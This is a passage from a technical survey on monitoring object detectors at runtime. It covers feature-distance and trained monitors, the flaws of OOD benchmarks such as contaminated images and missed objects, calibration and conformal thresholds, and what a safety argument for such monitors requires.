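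Dario and colleagues also run a third monitor, which checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the permitted approach. Together, the three monitors catch 48% of the errors on the original images and reject 39% of the images the detector gets right. Dario and colleagues describe the resulting loss of availability as too high for safety-critical use.

Counting images can itself give too favourable a picture. In a driving simulator, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues had a pedestrian step out from between parked cars and tested an emergency braking system in 53 runs with disturbed camera images. The monitor checked image contrast and whether boxes jumped implausibly between frames, and any alarm stopped the car. They evaluated it twice:

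| What counts as a failure | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error by the detector in one frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| A collision with the pedestrian | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor catches 76% of the errors and falsely flags only 9% of the good frames under the first definition. Under the second, it prevents half of the accidents but loses 80% of the driving time. The loss is so large because an alarm ends the run, so one early false alarm removes all the frames that follow. A feature-distance monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame would have the same problem if every alarm stopped the car.

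### Monitoring without failure labels

Supporters of distance monitors can argue that these tests favour trained monitors, which learn from recorded failures, while distance monitors need no such record and are meant for unforeseen conditions. The results on sketches and handicrafts give this argument some support, since neither kind of monitor was trained on them and distance did better.

But on average over the six unusual domains, the trained monitor had higher recall than distance and an AUROC 11 points higher, although all of its labelled failures came from ordinary COCO photographs. So what it learned about failures on familiar images carried over, at least in part, to unfamiliar ones. Its lead in AUROC is evidence against the idea that distance is generally the better choice for unforeseen conditions.

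Avoiding failure labels also saves less work than it seems to, because anyone who trains a detector already has images with labelled objects, and comparing the detector's boxes with those labels produces the failure labels automatically. The distance monitors in these tests also use failure labels. Zimmermann and colleagues fit theirs only to photographs where the detector found every person. Yatbaz and colleagues store only frames without a failure and choose the alarm threshold on labelled validation frames.

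Choosing a threshold is a problem for both kinds of monitor when the threat is unknown. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) compares ways to choose thresholds for neural-network monitors, though not yet for object detection. Monitors performed worse when their developers did not know the threat in advance, and adding examples of generic threats when choosing the threshold could make performance worse still. The paper points out that published results often assume such knowledge, because researchers either choose the threshold using data similar to the test data or report measures such as AUROC that need no threshold. An AUROC of 68.9% on unusual domains therefore probably overstates how well a distance monitor would perform with a threshold chosen on ordinary photographs.

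Dario and colleagues defend monitors that flag unusual inputs on precautionary grounds. Severe fog or noise is rare, so they consider it acceptable to reject nearly all such images, including many that the detector would get right. They would run this check first, then use a monitor of the detector's internal values on the images that pass. Their argument is reasonable for the rare images, but most wrong rejections are of ordinary ones. If 2% of landing images showed dense fog and the rest were like the original test set, the image-property monitor would wrongly reject 16% of all images, and more than nine tenths of those would have no fog.

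## Benchmarks with unfamiliar objects

Most research on box-level distance concerns semantic shift. It tests whether boxes around objects of classes the detector never learned are further from the training data than usual. Du, Wang and colleagues introduced the standard benchmark in 2022 with their method VOS (virtual outlier synthesis). They train a detector on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 labelled classes, or on the driving images of BDD100K. They then run it on images chosen to contain none of the training classes, taken from COCO and OpenImages, another large photograph collection. Any box on these images should therefore be a mistake, such as a giraffe labelled "horse".

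The test measures how well the monitor separates boxes on the training dataset's own test images, which all count as ID, from boxes on the other images, which all count as OOD. ID boxes are the positive class, so the FPR95 is the share of OOD boxes that the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of ID boxes. Lee, Park and Kang use a Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL VOC and count 17,155 ID boxes, 1,216 OOD boxes from COCO and 2,171 from OpenImages.

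### Methods built for the benchmark

VOS retrains the detector to score artificial outliers differently from real objects. It fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and draws the outliers from the low-probability regions of these Gaussians. Two later methods leave the detector unchanged.

SAFE, the method of Wilson and colleagues, uses backbone layers where batch normalisation accompanies a residual connection. Batch normalisation rescales activations with means and variances from the training data. These statistics may not fit an unfamiliar object, which can then produce abnormally large activations. SAFE crops the features inside each predicted box, joins the layers into one vector, and passes it to a small network that decides whether the object is familiar. Wilson and colleagues train this network without any unfamiliar objects. They alter the training images instead:

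$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

SAFE trains a network to tell original objects from altered ones, which stand in for unfamiliar objects. The alteration moves every pixel value by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the detector's loss $J$. On OpenImages, SAFE lowered the best FPR95 from 48.3% to 17.7%.

In *BAM*, Wu, He and colleagues (2024) adapt the recorded-range method to detected objects. They argue that one Gaussian per class fits poorly when a class forms several groups in feature space. BAM therefore uses several clusters per class and widens their recorded ranges until the ranges cover 95% of the ID vectors. In 14 of 18 comparisons on driving data, BAM's FPR95 was more than 10% lower than that of VOS. BAM added 0.3 milliseconds to a 40.8-millisecond detector pass.

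### Errors that the test leaves out

A good result shows that a monitor can recognise one kind of false positive, but it provides much less evidence about misses. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes the benefit of VOS as fewer false positives among the detected objects.

The test includes an unfamiliar object only if the detector draws a box around it. *FindMeIfYouCan* counted the images on which Faster R-CNN drew no box. For the detector trained on PASCAL VOC, these were 36% of the COCO images and 27% of the OpenImages ones, and for the detector trained on BDD100K, they were 45% and 59%. Suppose 100 images each show one unfamiliar animal, the detector draws boxes around 40 of them, and the monitor flags 36 of those boxes. The monitor scores 90%, although 60 animals had no box for it to check. Ignoring an animal may be correct, or it may be dangerous because the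 animal is standing in the road, but the benchmark score is the same in both cases.

Improving the detector can make the monitor look worse. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) retrained a YOLOv10 driving detector to treat objects that resemble its classes as background. On 1,000 images of other similar-looking objects, the number of false boxes fell from 701 to 133, while performance on the known classes fell by only about one percentage point. A nearest-neighbour monitor accepted 363 of the original 701 boxes (52%) and 80 of the remaining 133 (60%). The FPR95 measures this acceptance rate, so it got worse even though far fewer false boxes got through.

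The benchmark also cannot show whether the detector still finds known objects, because its OOD images are meant to contain none. Recall and mAP are therefore unavailable for comparison with the distance. Testing the monotonic hypothesis for recall under semantic shift would require images with both known and unfamiliar objects.

The test also leaves out errors on the ID images, because it counts every box on them as correct. He and colleagues used another detector to estimate that the PASCAL VOC test images contain 12,648 objects of known classes. If that is about right, at least 4,500 of the 17,155 ID boxes must be duplicates or mistakes. A test of failure prediction would reward a monitor for flagging these boxes, but this test penalises it.

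### Known objects in the "unknown" images

He and colleagues searched the benchmark's 1,852 OOD images from OpenImages with a detector that recognises more than 500 classes, and found known objects in 104 of them (5.6%). These images held 220 known objects, equal to 12.75% of all the boxes drawn by the detector trained on PASCAL VOC and 13.77% of those drawn by the one trained on BDD100K. The share of boxes is higher than the share of images, presumably because detectors readily draw boxes around the classes they were trained to find.

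If a monitor correctly accepts one of these boxes, the test counts it as an error. Let $f$ be the true FPR95, and suppose that 13% of the supposedly OOD boxes show known objects, of which the monitor accepts 95%. The measured value is then

$$0.87f + 0.13 \times 0.95$$

A true FPR95 of 50% becomes 56%, and a true value of 20% becomes 30%, so the contamination raises the figure most for good monitors. He and colleagues removed the contaminated images and found that they had inflated FPR95 by a similar amount, 9.85 points with PASCAL VOC and 5.58 with BDD100K. Published results on this benchmark therefore probably understate how well monitors recognise unfamiliar objects. *FindMeIfYouCan* reports the same problem from an inspection of the images, which found people or parts of people in 106 and dining tables in 142. In many of the images with tables, annotators had labelled the food and cutlery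 but not the table.

The ID test images can also contain unfamiliar objects. He and colleagues estimate that 8.7% of those in PASCAL VOC and 16.5% of those in BDD100K do. If the detector draws a box around a camel in one of these images and the monitor flags it, that counts as a false alarm. Keeping 95% of the ID boxes then requires a higher distance threshold, which lets more unfamiliar objects through.

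He and colleagues also found known objects with very large distances, such as birds with rare shapes or colours. Some were further away than most of the unfamiliar objects. If the detector labelled these birds correctly, they are distant successes, which count against the image version of the monotonic hypothesis for single boxes. Removing such outliers lowered the FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour distance from 54% to 45%. But He and colleagues chose the outliers with a distance-based method, and deleting the familiar objects with the largest distances is bound to improve a distance score.

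### More unfamiliar objects, fewer boxes

*FindMeIfYouCan* removes the contaminated images, adds some new ones, and sorts them all by how much they differ from the training classes. For detectors trained on PASCAL VOC, "near" images show objects similar to a known class, such as zebras (similar to horses), foxes (dogs) or laptops (televisions), and "far" images show other objects. For detectors trained on BDD100K, all the images are "farther", because photographs of food or animals have little in common with street scenes. The six resulting sets contain 7,767 images.

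Unlike the original test, the benchmark also uses the labels of the unfamiliar objects. An object counts as localised if its IoU with a box is at least 0.5. Unknown recall is the share of unfamiliar objects that the detector localises and the monitor flags. The normalised open-set error is the share that the detector localises but the monitor accepts as a known class. The remaining objects have no matching box. The table gives these shares for the Mahalanobis distance on the COCO images.

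| Detector and images | AUROC | Flagged as unknown | Accepted as known | No matching box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, near | 59.8% | 0.2% | 44.6% | 55.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, far | 64.9% | 0.1% | 20.6% | 79.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, farther | 89.5% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 94.9% |
| RT-DETR, near | 96.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% | 76.3% |
| RT-DETR, far | 87.2% | 6.6% | 0.7% | 92.7% |
| RT-DETR, farther | 99.1% | 25.0% | 0.2% | 74.8% |

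On near images, the same distance formula is not much better than guessing with Faster R-CNN and almost perfect with RT-DETR. But even with RT-DETR, the system flags fewer than a quarter of the near objects, because the detector never localises most of them.

With Faster R-CNN, the AUROC rises from 60% to 90% as the objects become less familiar. *FindMeIfYouCan* says that this kind of trend "falsely suggests" an easier task. The share of objects without a matching box also grows, from 55% to 95%, so the AUROC covers a shrinking share of the objects. Averaged over detectors, monitors correctly flag about 14% of near objects. In the farther images, they flag about 3% with scores that use the class outputs and 9% with scores that use only features.

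The trend has exceptions. RT-DETR separates near objects better than far ones, and it localises at least as many farther objects as near ones. The detector also changes between the far and farther sets, from one trained on varied photographs to one trained on street scenes. The near and far sets share a detector, so comparing them better isolates the effect of the objects.

If performance means not mistaking unfamiliar objects for known ones, this comparison is also relevant to the monotonic hypothesis, but it shows no consistent relation between distance and such mistakes. Before any monitoring, Faster R-CNN draws a matching box around 45% of the near COCO objects and 21% of the far ones. The boxes on far images are slightly easier to separate from ID boxes, which suggests larger distances, but the detector makes fewer mistakes on those objects, contrary to the hypothesis. With RT-DETR,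 both separability and the share of localised objects fall from near to far, as the hypothesis predicts. On OpenImages, the AUROC hardly changes between near and far for either detector, while the share of localised objects falls by about half or more.

The older metrics, AUROC and FPR95, are still informative. Across all methods, detectors and image sets, they correlated moderately with most of the new measures (absolute correlations of 0.56 to 0.70), but not with unknown precision, the share of flagged boxes that match a labelled unfamiliar object.

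### What else the score responds to

Lee, Park and Kang measured how much box size and contact with the image edge affect false alarms. With one threshold for all boxes of the PASCAL VOC detector, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0.05% in one group of boxes to 20.1% in another. On BDD100K, it ranged from 0% to 36.6%. Small boxes and boxes at the edge had the most false alarms.

PLUM corrects for this by ranking each box within its own size and edge group. Before ranking, it fits a line to distance as a function of the logarithm of box area in each group, and subtracts it. The correction narrowed the range of false-alarm rates to 0.8–7.5% on PASCAL VOC and 2.6–5.8% on BDD100K. Averaged over the two OOD sets, the AUROC rose from 74.2% to 93.0% on PASCAL VOC, and from 94.4% to 96.3% on BDD100K.

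The choice of layer made as much difference. Lee, Park and Kang applied the same distance to the vector just before Faster R-CNN's output layer, which *FindMeIfYouCan* also uses for its Mahalanobis distance. The average AUROC on PASCAL VOC was 58.5% without the size correction and 65.0% with it. Poor results for the Mahalanobis distance on this detector are therefore due to the choice of features as well as the distance formula.

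In one case, Deformable DETR trained on BDD100K, the correction lowered the AUROC from 95.8% to 94.4%, mainly because it removed the effect of boxes touching the edge of the image. Only 2.7% of ID boxes touched the edge, compared with about a third of OOD boxes, so a monitor that checked only edge contact would have an AUROC of about 65%. Boxes at the edge also tend to have large distances whatever they contain, which raised the AUROC of the uncorrected distance.

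A subtler problem is that the ID and OOD boxes come from different datasets, so a score could separate them by photographic style or typical scenery without using the objects. Lee, Park and Kang tested this by placing boxes of the same sizes on empty background. A score that responds only to objects should have an AUROC of 50% on these boxes. SAFE's AUROC differed from 50% by 21 to 44 points, depending on the pair of datasets. PLUM's was within 6 points of 50% on three pairs but was 73.5% on the fourth, PASCAL VOC against OpenImages.

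In another check, Lee, Park and Kang also took the known objects from COCO, so that familiar and unfamiliar objects came from the same collection. SAFE's AUROC fell by 28.4 points from 78.6% in the standard test, which leaves it close to guessing. PLUM's changed by 0.6 points and VOS's by 0.1. The evidence on VOS is mixed, though. They also cite a study by Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi in which the advantage of VOS largely disappeared when all the objects came from COCO.

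The table gives the AUROC of five methods on the standard benchmark with Faster R-CNN.

| Method | VOC, COCO | VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 58.0% | 55.4% | 88.1% | 87.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 84.7% | 82.0% | 90.1% | 90.8% |
| VOS | 89.6% | 85.7% | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| SAFE | 78.6% | 90.7% | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| PLUM | 91.5% | 94.5% | 95.1% | 97.5% |

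PLUM is the best of the five on every pair, but a high AUROC still leaves many false alarms when unfamiliar objects are rare. The BDD100K and COCO pair has 206,339 ID boxes and 2,382 OOD boxes. A threshold that flags 5% of the ID boxes produces about 10,300 false alarms. It catches 76% of the OOD boxes, or about 1,800, so only 15% of the alarms are correct.

The correction may also make the distance a worse predictor of detection performance. Small objects and objects cut off by the edge are usually harder to detect, and the uncorrected distance tends to be large for their boxes. Some of what PLUM removes as a nuisance could therefore help predict errors on known classes. Lee, Park and Kang do not test this, since their benchmark does not measure whether ID boxes are correct.

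### New classes or a new appearance?

Research on classifiers had already found that OOD scores react more strongly to changes in appearance than to new classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky reported this in 2023 after building ImageNet-OOD, a set of images that show new classes but otherwise look much like ImageNet photographs. Newer scores were also barely better than plain confidence at recognising the new classes.

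Later work partly supports this. SAFE's results on background boxes clearly show the same problem in object detection, but the small changes for PLUM and VOS in the COCO check show that not every score depends so heavily on the source of the images. Newer classifiers are also much better at separating new classes of similar appearance. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports AUROCs on ImageNet-OOD of 85.6% for the older network ResNet-50 and 96.2% for EVA02-L, with the best of 21 scores for EVA02-L. These figures do not show whether the scores are still more sensitive to appearance, because testing that would require a comparison with familiar classes under changed conditions.

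*Fi-ImageNet-1k* also shows that contamination affects classification benchmarks. Researchers had manually checked a sample of 400 from one set of 50,000 supposedly unfamiliar images and removed every image with a known object, which left 235. The best AUROC for EVA02-L was 83.3% on the full set and 91.3% on the cleaned sample.

Sensitivity to appearance can help a monitor predict lost recall, because fog and blur hide known objects. It becomes a problem when developers choose a monitor by its results on unfamiliar objects. They might pick one that mainly detects when images come from a different photo collection, and it might not flag a horse on a road that looks like the training images.

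## Monitors trained on measured performance and what calibration adds

A developer with labelled images can measure the detector's performance and fit the monitor to it. One option is to train a network to predict performance from the detector's features. A monitor trained this way far outperformed plain distances on ordinary COCO photographs. Calibration instead keeps the feature distance and uses the labelled images to estimate the detector's performance at each distance.

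Calibration can do less than training. A calibration curve that falls with distance converts each distance into a predicted performance, but it leaves the order of the images unchanged, so the AUROC and the Spearman correlation also stay the same. If a foggy image has a distance of 4 and a noisy one has a distance of 3, any such curve predicts worse performance on the foggy image, even if the detector does worse on the noisy one.

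### Predicting mAP over ten frames

*Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) describes an early trained monitor, which predicts the detector's mAP over a sliding window of ten video frames. It uses windows because tiny changes in viewpoint can make the mAP jump from one frame to the next. The monitor sorts each window into one of five mAP ranges, each 0.2 wide, and raises an alarm for the two ranges below 0.4.

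The monitor averages each backbone map over its channels. This keeps the layout of the scene, which global average pooling discards by averaging over cells, but loses which channels were active. A small network then combines the maps of all ten frames, from the early layers to the late ones.

Rahman and colleagues trained the detector on one driving dataset, trained the monitor on another and usually tested both on a third. The monitor therefore learned from errors that the detector made on unfamiliar roads. Rahman and colleagues compared this monitor with two other trained monitors. The table gives the range of results across two detectors and four dataset combinations, with windows below 0.4 as the positive class.

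| Monitor uses | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of low-mAP windows |
|---|---|---|
| All backbone layers, layout kept | 86–93% | 5–13% |
| Last backbone layer, averaged over cells | 56–75% | 46–91% |
| Statistics of the predicted boxes | 53–65% | 71–95% |

All three learned from measured mAP, so labels alone do not explain the gap. Which layers are used and how they are condensed matter a great deal, as they do for distances. The figures are only approximate because some contradict each other. In one set-up, the best monitor catches 95.3% of the low-mAP windows with 5% false alarms, yet the reported false-alarm rate for catching 95% is 10.9%. The monitor also put 18% to 35% of the windows in the wrong mAP range. Rahman and colleagues did not test a feature distance.

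### Predicting recall and precision at every threshold

The mAP combines all confidence thresholds, but an operator has to choose one. The monitor in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, called DOBI, predicts the detector's recall, precision and number of false boxes at every threshold from a single unlabelled image. Its training has four steps:

1. Apply 17 kinds of degradation, such as blur, noise and fog, to labelled COCO photographs at severities 3 to 5. With the clean photographs, this gives 18 conditions.
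2. Run a fixed person detector, YOLOv10-Nano, on all of them and measure its curves for each condition.
3. Condense the three neck maps of each image into the average and the maximum of every channel.
4. Train a small network to predict, from these numbers, the curves of the condition that the image came from.

The target belongs to the condition and not to the image. If the features $z$ leave some doubt about the condition $w$, the best prediction is therefore a weighted mixture of the measured curves $B_w$:

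$$\hat B(\tau) = \sum_w p(w \mid z)\, B_w(\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the confidence threshold. Suppose the features suggest fog with probability 0.7 and noise with probability 0.3, and that recall at a threshold of 0.5 is 60% in fog and 30% in noise. The predicted recall is 51%. Confusing two conditions does little harm if the detector behaves similarly in both.

The test set contains 85,800 versions of 1,650 new photographs. Predicting the average precision-recall curve for every image gives an average error of 0.128 on a scale from 0 to 1. DOBI reduces this error to 0.054. A version of DOBI that used only statistics of the detector's confidence scores did little better than the average curve. Its error over three types of curve was 0.109, compared with 0.121 for the average curve and 0.044 for the full DOBI. For these degradations, the internal features contain information about performance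 that a summary of the scores lacks.

The practical gain is smaller. The researchers used the predicted curves to choose a confidence threshold for each image. The F1 score, averaged over the 18 conditions, was 0.641 with a threshold chosen on clean photographs, 0.660 with DOBI and 0.662 with the best threshold for each condition. But a single lower threshold for all images achieved about two thirds of DOBI's gain, with a score of 0.654. DOBI raised pooled recall from 51% to 57% but more than doubled false boxes per image, from 0.15 to 0.33.

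The F1 score was just as good when the researchers gave every image in a condition the same threshold, set to the average of DOBI's predictions for that condition. DOBI therefore identifies conditions in which the detector does badly, but gives little indication of which images within a condition are hard. It helps with the condition version of the monotonic hypothesis, but not the image version.

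### Behaviour distance and feature distance

DOBI also compares conditions by a behaviour distance, which measures how much the detector's recall, precision and false boxes differ between two conditions across all thresholds. If blur and noise affect the detector in the same way, their behaviour distance is close to zero, however different their features are. Unlike a feature distance, a behaviour distance requires labelled images.

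The researchers measured the behaviour distance between every pair of conditions and compared it with the distance between DOBI's predicted curves. The Spearman correlation between the two distances was 0.96 for the 18 conditions and 0.75 when each severity was treated as a separate condition, which gave 52. DOBI's predictions can therefore be used to identify which conditions affect the detector similarly, though less reliably when the differences are small. Neither distance is a feature distance, so these correlations are not evidence for the monotonic hypothesis.

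Another result is more relevant to the hypothesis and less encouraging. The researchers trained a classifier to identify the condition from the same features, and it was right for 76% of the test images. Conditions that it often confuses presumably have similar features, so if similar features meant similar performance, it should mostly confuse conditions with a small behaviour distance. But only 3 of 18 conditions were most often confused with their nearest neighbour in behaviour, and the Spearman correlation between confusion rate and behaviour distance was −0.11, which is weak. Confusion is an indirect measure of feature similarity, so this result casts doubt on the hypothesis but doesn't refute it.

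It is also hard to represent different kinds of error with a single distance. The researchers summarised each condition's change in recall as one number and its change in false boxes as another, and the two had a correlation of only 0.52. A distance that ranked the conditions perfectly by lost recall would therefore rank them poorly by false boxes.

### Conditions absent from training

A monitor trained on measured performance can fail on conditions that its training did not include. The researchers left one degradation at a time out of DOBI's training and then tested DOBI on it. The table gives the error of the predicted precision-recall curve.

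| Degradation left out | Average curve | DOBI without it | DOBI trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.229 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| Fog | 0.181 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| Glass blur | 0.099 | 0.161 | 0.051 |

DOBI transferred well to Gaussian noise, probably because the training data still included three similar kinds of noise. On glass blur, it did worse than a monitor that ignored the image, although the training data still included three other kinds of blur.

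In another experiment, the researchers trained on 307 conditions, including pairs of degradations at random strengths, and tested on 650 new combinations. The average error over three types of curve was 0.080, compared with 0.211 for the average curve. Combinations were considerably harder than single degradations at new strengths, where the error was 0.045.

They also tested a simpler lookup, which estimates how likely the image is to come from each training condition and weights the stored curves by those probabilities. Its average error on the new combinations (0.084) was slightly higher than DOBI's because it made more large errors, but it was more accurate on 54% of them. DOBI's advantage tended to grow with the distance between the new combination and the nearest training condition, but the correlation was weak (0.18 in magnitude). That distance compares the chosen degradation strengths,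 so it is neither a feature distance nor a behaviour distance. For new strengths of a single degradation, the lookup was more accurate almost every time.

To test real conditions, the researchers trained DOBI on BDD100K images from six combinations of place (city, highway or residential street) and time (day or night). On new images from the same dataset, DOBI reduced the curve error for vehicles from 0.068 to 0.031. A monitor that used only image brightness reached 0.037. When the researchers weighted the six conditions by their number of images, the two monitors' errors were practically equal, at 0.029 each.

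Before choosing these conditions, the researchers compared types of weather. In daylight, overcast skies, rain and snow changed the vehicle curves by about as much as the curves varied between two samples of the same condition. Night changed them at least about four times as much. A distance monitor that flagged every rainy daytime image would therefore be flagging a change that hardly affected this detector. The curves also differed clearly between city and highway images in daylight, partly because vehicles look smaller on highways.

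### From distance to expected loss

OOD detectors normally compare their scores with a threshold. In *Runtime Verification for Visual Deep Learning Systems With Loss Prediction*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) instead use the scores to predict the network's loss, which measures how wrong its output is. They found that the best threshold for one type and severity of shift did not necessarily suit another, but that the scores were often fairly strongly related to the loss.

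They fitted a generalised linear model, a simple regression, on artificially altered images and tested it on natural shifts. On images of polyps (growths in the bowel), the average error was 5% of the loss, equivalent to 0.03 in the IoU between the predicted and true outlines. This is a good result for a model fitted on artificial shifts, but outlining one kind of growth is a much narrower task than detecting everyone in a street.

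An alarm can also help to estimate accuracy over a longer period. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, first estimate the share $p$ of OOD inputs from the alarm rate. If the OOD detector flags a share $c$ of OOD inputs and a share $f$ of ID inputs, the overall alarm rate $a$ is $pc + (1-p)f$, which gives

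$$p = \frac{a-f}{c-f}$$

Suppose $c$ is 80%, $f$ is 10% and the OOD detector flags 31% of the inputs. Then $p$ is 30%. If the network is right on 90% of ID inputs and 60% of OOD inputs, its estimated accuracy is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%. In tests on five datasets, such estimates were typically off by 1 to 10 percentage points.

The 60% figure comes from labelled examples of known shifts. If the network is right on only 30% of the flagged inputs under a new shift, its real accuracy is 72%, but the estimate stays at 81% as long as the alarm rate does not change. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, also found shifts that did not reduce accuracy, in records of income and hospital readmission. It therefore adds a direct estimate of lost accuracy and uses its measure of distributional difference only to confirm that a shift has occurred.

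### A worked calibration

Suppose a developer sorts 5,000 labelled images by feature distance, divides them into five bins of 1,000, and measures the mAP in each. The values are 0.50, 0.48, 0.49, 0.35 and 0.20. They generally fall but rise slightly from the second bin to the third.

Isotonic regression finds the curve that never rises and is closest to the measured values in squared error. Where neighbouring values are in the wrong order, it replaces them with their average:

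| Bin, from nearest to furthest | Measured mAP | Fitted mAP | Alarm with a floor of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | no |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.485 | no |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.485 | no |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.35 | yes |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | yes |

If the developer wants an mAP of at least 0.45, the distance threshold goes at the end of the third bin. (The mAP of a merged bin need not equal the average of the two mAPs, so a careful developer would recompute it on the 2,000 images.)

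The small rise between the second and third bins could be chance. DOBI measured how much a condition's curves vary with the number of images, and found a typical deviation of 0.024 with 200 images and 0.009 with 1,200. A developer with small bins could easily mistake noise for a violation of the monotonic hypothesis, or miss a real violation.

Isotonic regression assumes that performance falls with distance and does not test whether it does. If the five values came in the opposite order, from 0.20 in the nearest bin to 0.50 in the furthest, the fitted curve would be flat at 0.404. The monitor would then always raise an alarm with a floor of 0.45 and never with a floor of 0.40. The developer should therefore look at the measured values as well as the fitted ones.

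Suppose the vehicle gets a new camera whose images all have distances in the second bin, and the detector's mAP on them is 0.30. The monitor predicts 0.485 and raises no alarm. The calibration was correct for the images the developer had, but it does not apply to a condition with small distances and poor performance.

Labelling images from the new camera helps, but it makes the monitor flag many more of the original images. If the developer adds 1,000 of these labelled images to the second bin, its mAP falls to about 0.39. Isotonic regression then pools the second and third bins at about 0.42, which is below the floor, so the threshold moves to the end of the first bin. The monitor now flags images from the new camera, but it also flags 80% of the original images instead of 40%. Half of those flagged original images come from bins in which the detector met the floor. To separate the new camera's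 images from the old images in the second bin, the monitor would need information other than the distance.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

A conformal threshold uses the ranks of distances on held-out ID images, much as PLUM does for boxes. With $n$ such images and an accepted false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest distance, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

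With 999 images and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 950. A new image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, and 50 of these lie above the threshold, so the chance of an alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee requires exchangeable images, as PLUM's does, but it holds for any distance, even a useless one. The 5% limit applies to the average over possible sets of held-out images, so the rate for one set can be somewhat higher.

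The false-alarm guarantee does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. Suppose the detector fails on 1,000 of 10,000 ordinary frames and the monitor flags 500 frames, as intended. If distance is unrelated to failure, about 50 of the flagged frames are failures and the monitor misses the other 950. If the failures all have small distances, the monitor misses all 1,000. The guarantee holds in both cases. It does not cover frames taken in fog or with a new camera.

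A developer can apply the same method to recorded failures. With 99 failed frames, if the alarm threshold is set at the fifth-smallest of their distances, the probability of missing a new failure is at most 5%. This bound holds only if new failures are of the same kind and occur in the same proportions as the recorded ones. The threshold can also produce an impractical number of alarms, as in the laser-scan test described earlier.

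*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) extends conformal guarantees to systems that differ from the one used for calibration, and tests them on a simulated robot arm. The method needs an upper bound on the size of the distribution shift. Engineers may be able to provide this bound for a known change in a robot, but probably not for all the weather, streets and cameras a detector might be used with.

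A monitor also cannot be guaranteed to detect an arbitrary change quickly, as *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) points out. In its flight-simulator tests, an alert came after 13 to 17 time steps on average when day turned to night, and after 19 to 25 when the camera was askew. Testing a distance threshold on natural shifts does not show that it will detect deliberate manipulation.

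### What a safety argument needs

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, set out four requirements for a system in which an OOD detector checks a neural network:

1. The OOD detector accepts only inputs from the operating domain that people have specified. If the vehicle must not drive in snow, the OOD detector has to reject snowy images.
2. When the system reports that it is uncertain, this counts as a correct output.
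3. When the system is certain, its error rate stays below a fixed limit.
4. Whenever the network is uncertain, the OOD detector rejects the input.

For a distance threshold, the developer therefore has to show that the network's error rate is below the limit on the inputs that the threshold accepts. This requirement is weaker than the worst-case guarantee discussed under theory, because it limits a rate and allows occasional large errors. It also does not require the monotonic hypothesis, since the order of the accepted images is irrelevant. A conformal false-alarm rate is not evidence that the requirement is met, because it does not measure the network's errors. The threshold in the worked calibration comes closer to providing that evidence, but only for the mix of images in the five bins.

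Cheng and colleagues describe three practical difficulties. First, the developer needs a representative sample, such as a year of driving by a fleet, that includes situations outside the operating domain. Second, the developer has to establish when the network is uncertain without relying on the network's own confidence. Cheng and colleagues suggest running the network on many slightly altered copies of an input. Third, some domains are impossible to recognise from images. If a vehicle may drive only in Munich, a typical OOD detector will not flag a street in another German city.

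A monitor that rejected every image would satisfy the first and fourth requirements, so a developer also has to report how much useful output remains.

### Moving a threshold to another condition

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) choose a threshold in one condition and test it in another. Their detector finds cars in laser scans and consists of four separately trained networks. One uncertainty score rises when the networks disagree about a box, and another rises when their confidence falls. Neither score is a feature distance, but using a threshold in a new condition can cause the same problems for any score.

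They choose a threshold that keeps the share of wrong detections among those accepted, averaged over frames, below a limit. The statistical guarantee applies only to data like those used to choose the threshold. They then apply the same threshold in another condition. The table lists four changes of condition after which, for at least one of the scores, the share exceeded a limit of 10% on at least four of five random divisions of the data.

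| Change | AUROC of the score | Share of all detections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 91.5% → 84.5% | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 72.9% → 65.5% | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 84.4% → 85.6% | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 74.9% → 90.5% | 35% → 55% |

In the last two rows, the score separates correct from wrong detections at least as well as before, but the threshold no longer works. One reason is that wrong detections become more common. Suppose a threshold rejects 80% of wrong detections and 10% of correct ones. If 20 of 100 detections are wrong, it accepts 4 wrong and 72 correct ones, so 5% of the accepted detections are wrong. If 50 are wrong, it accepts 10 wrong and 45 correct ones, so the share rises to 18% even though the AUROC is the same.

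The scores also shifted between nuScenes and KITTI. The threshold from nuScenes accepted 8% of the wrong detections there and about 25% of those on KITTI. Each dataset had its own trained detector, so the comparison involves a change of detector as well as of place and sensor. The shift is a reason to choose a new threshold after any retraining.

At a stricter limit of 1%, some transferred thresholds still worked, but they accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. Patel and Jung therefore recommend always reporting this share alongside the limit.

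They also calculate how much data such a claim requires. To show with error probability $\delta$ that the share is below a limit $\alpha$, a developer needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

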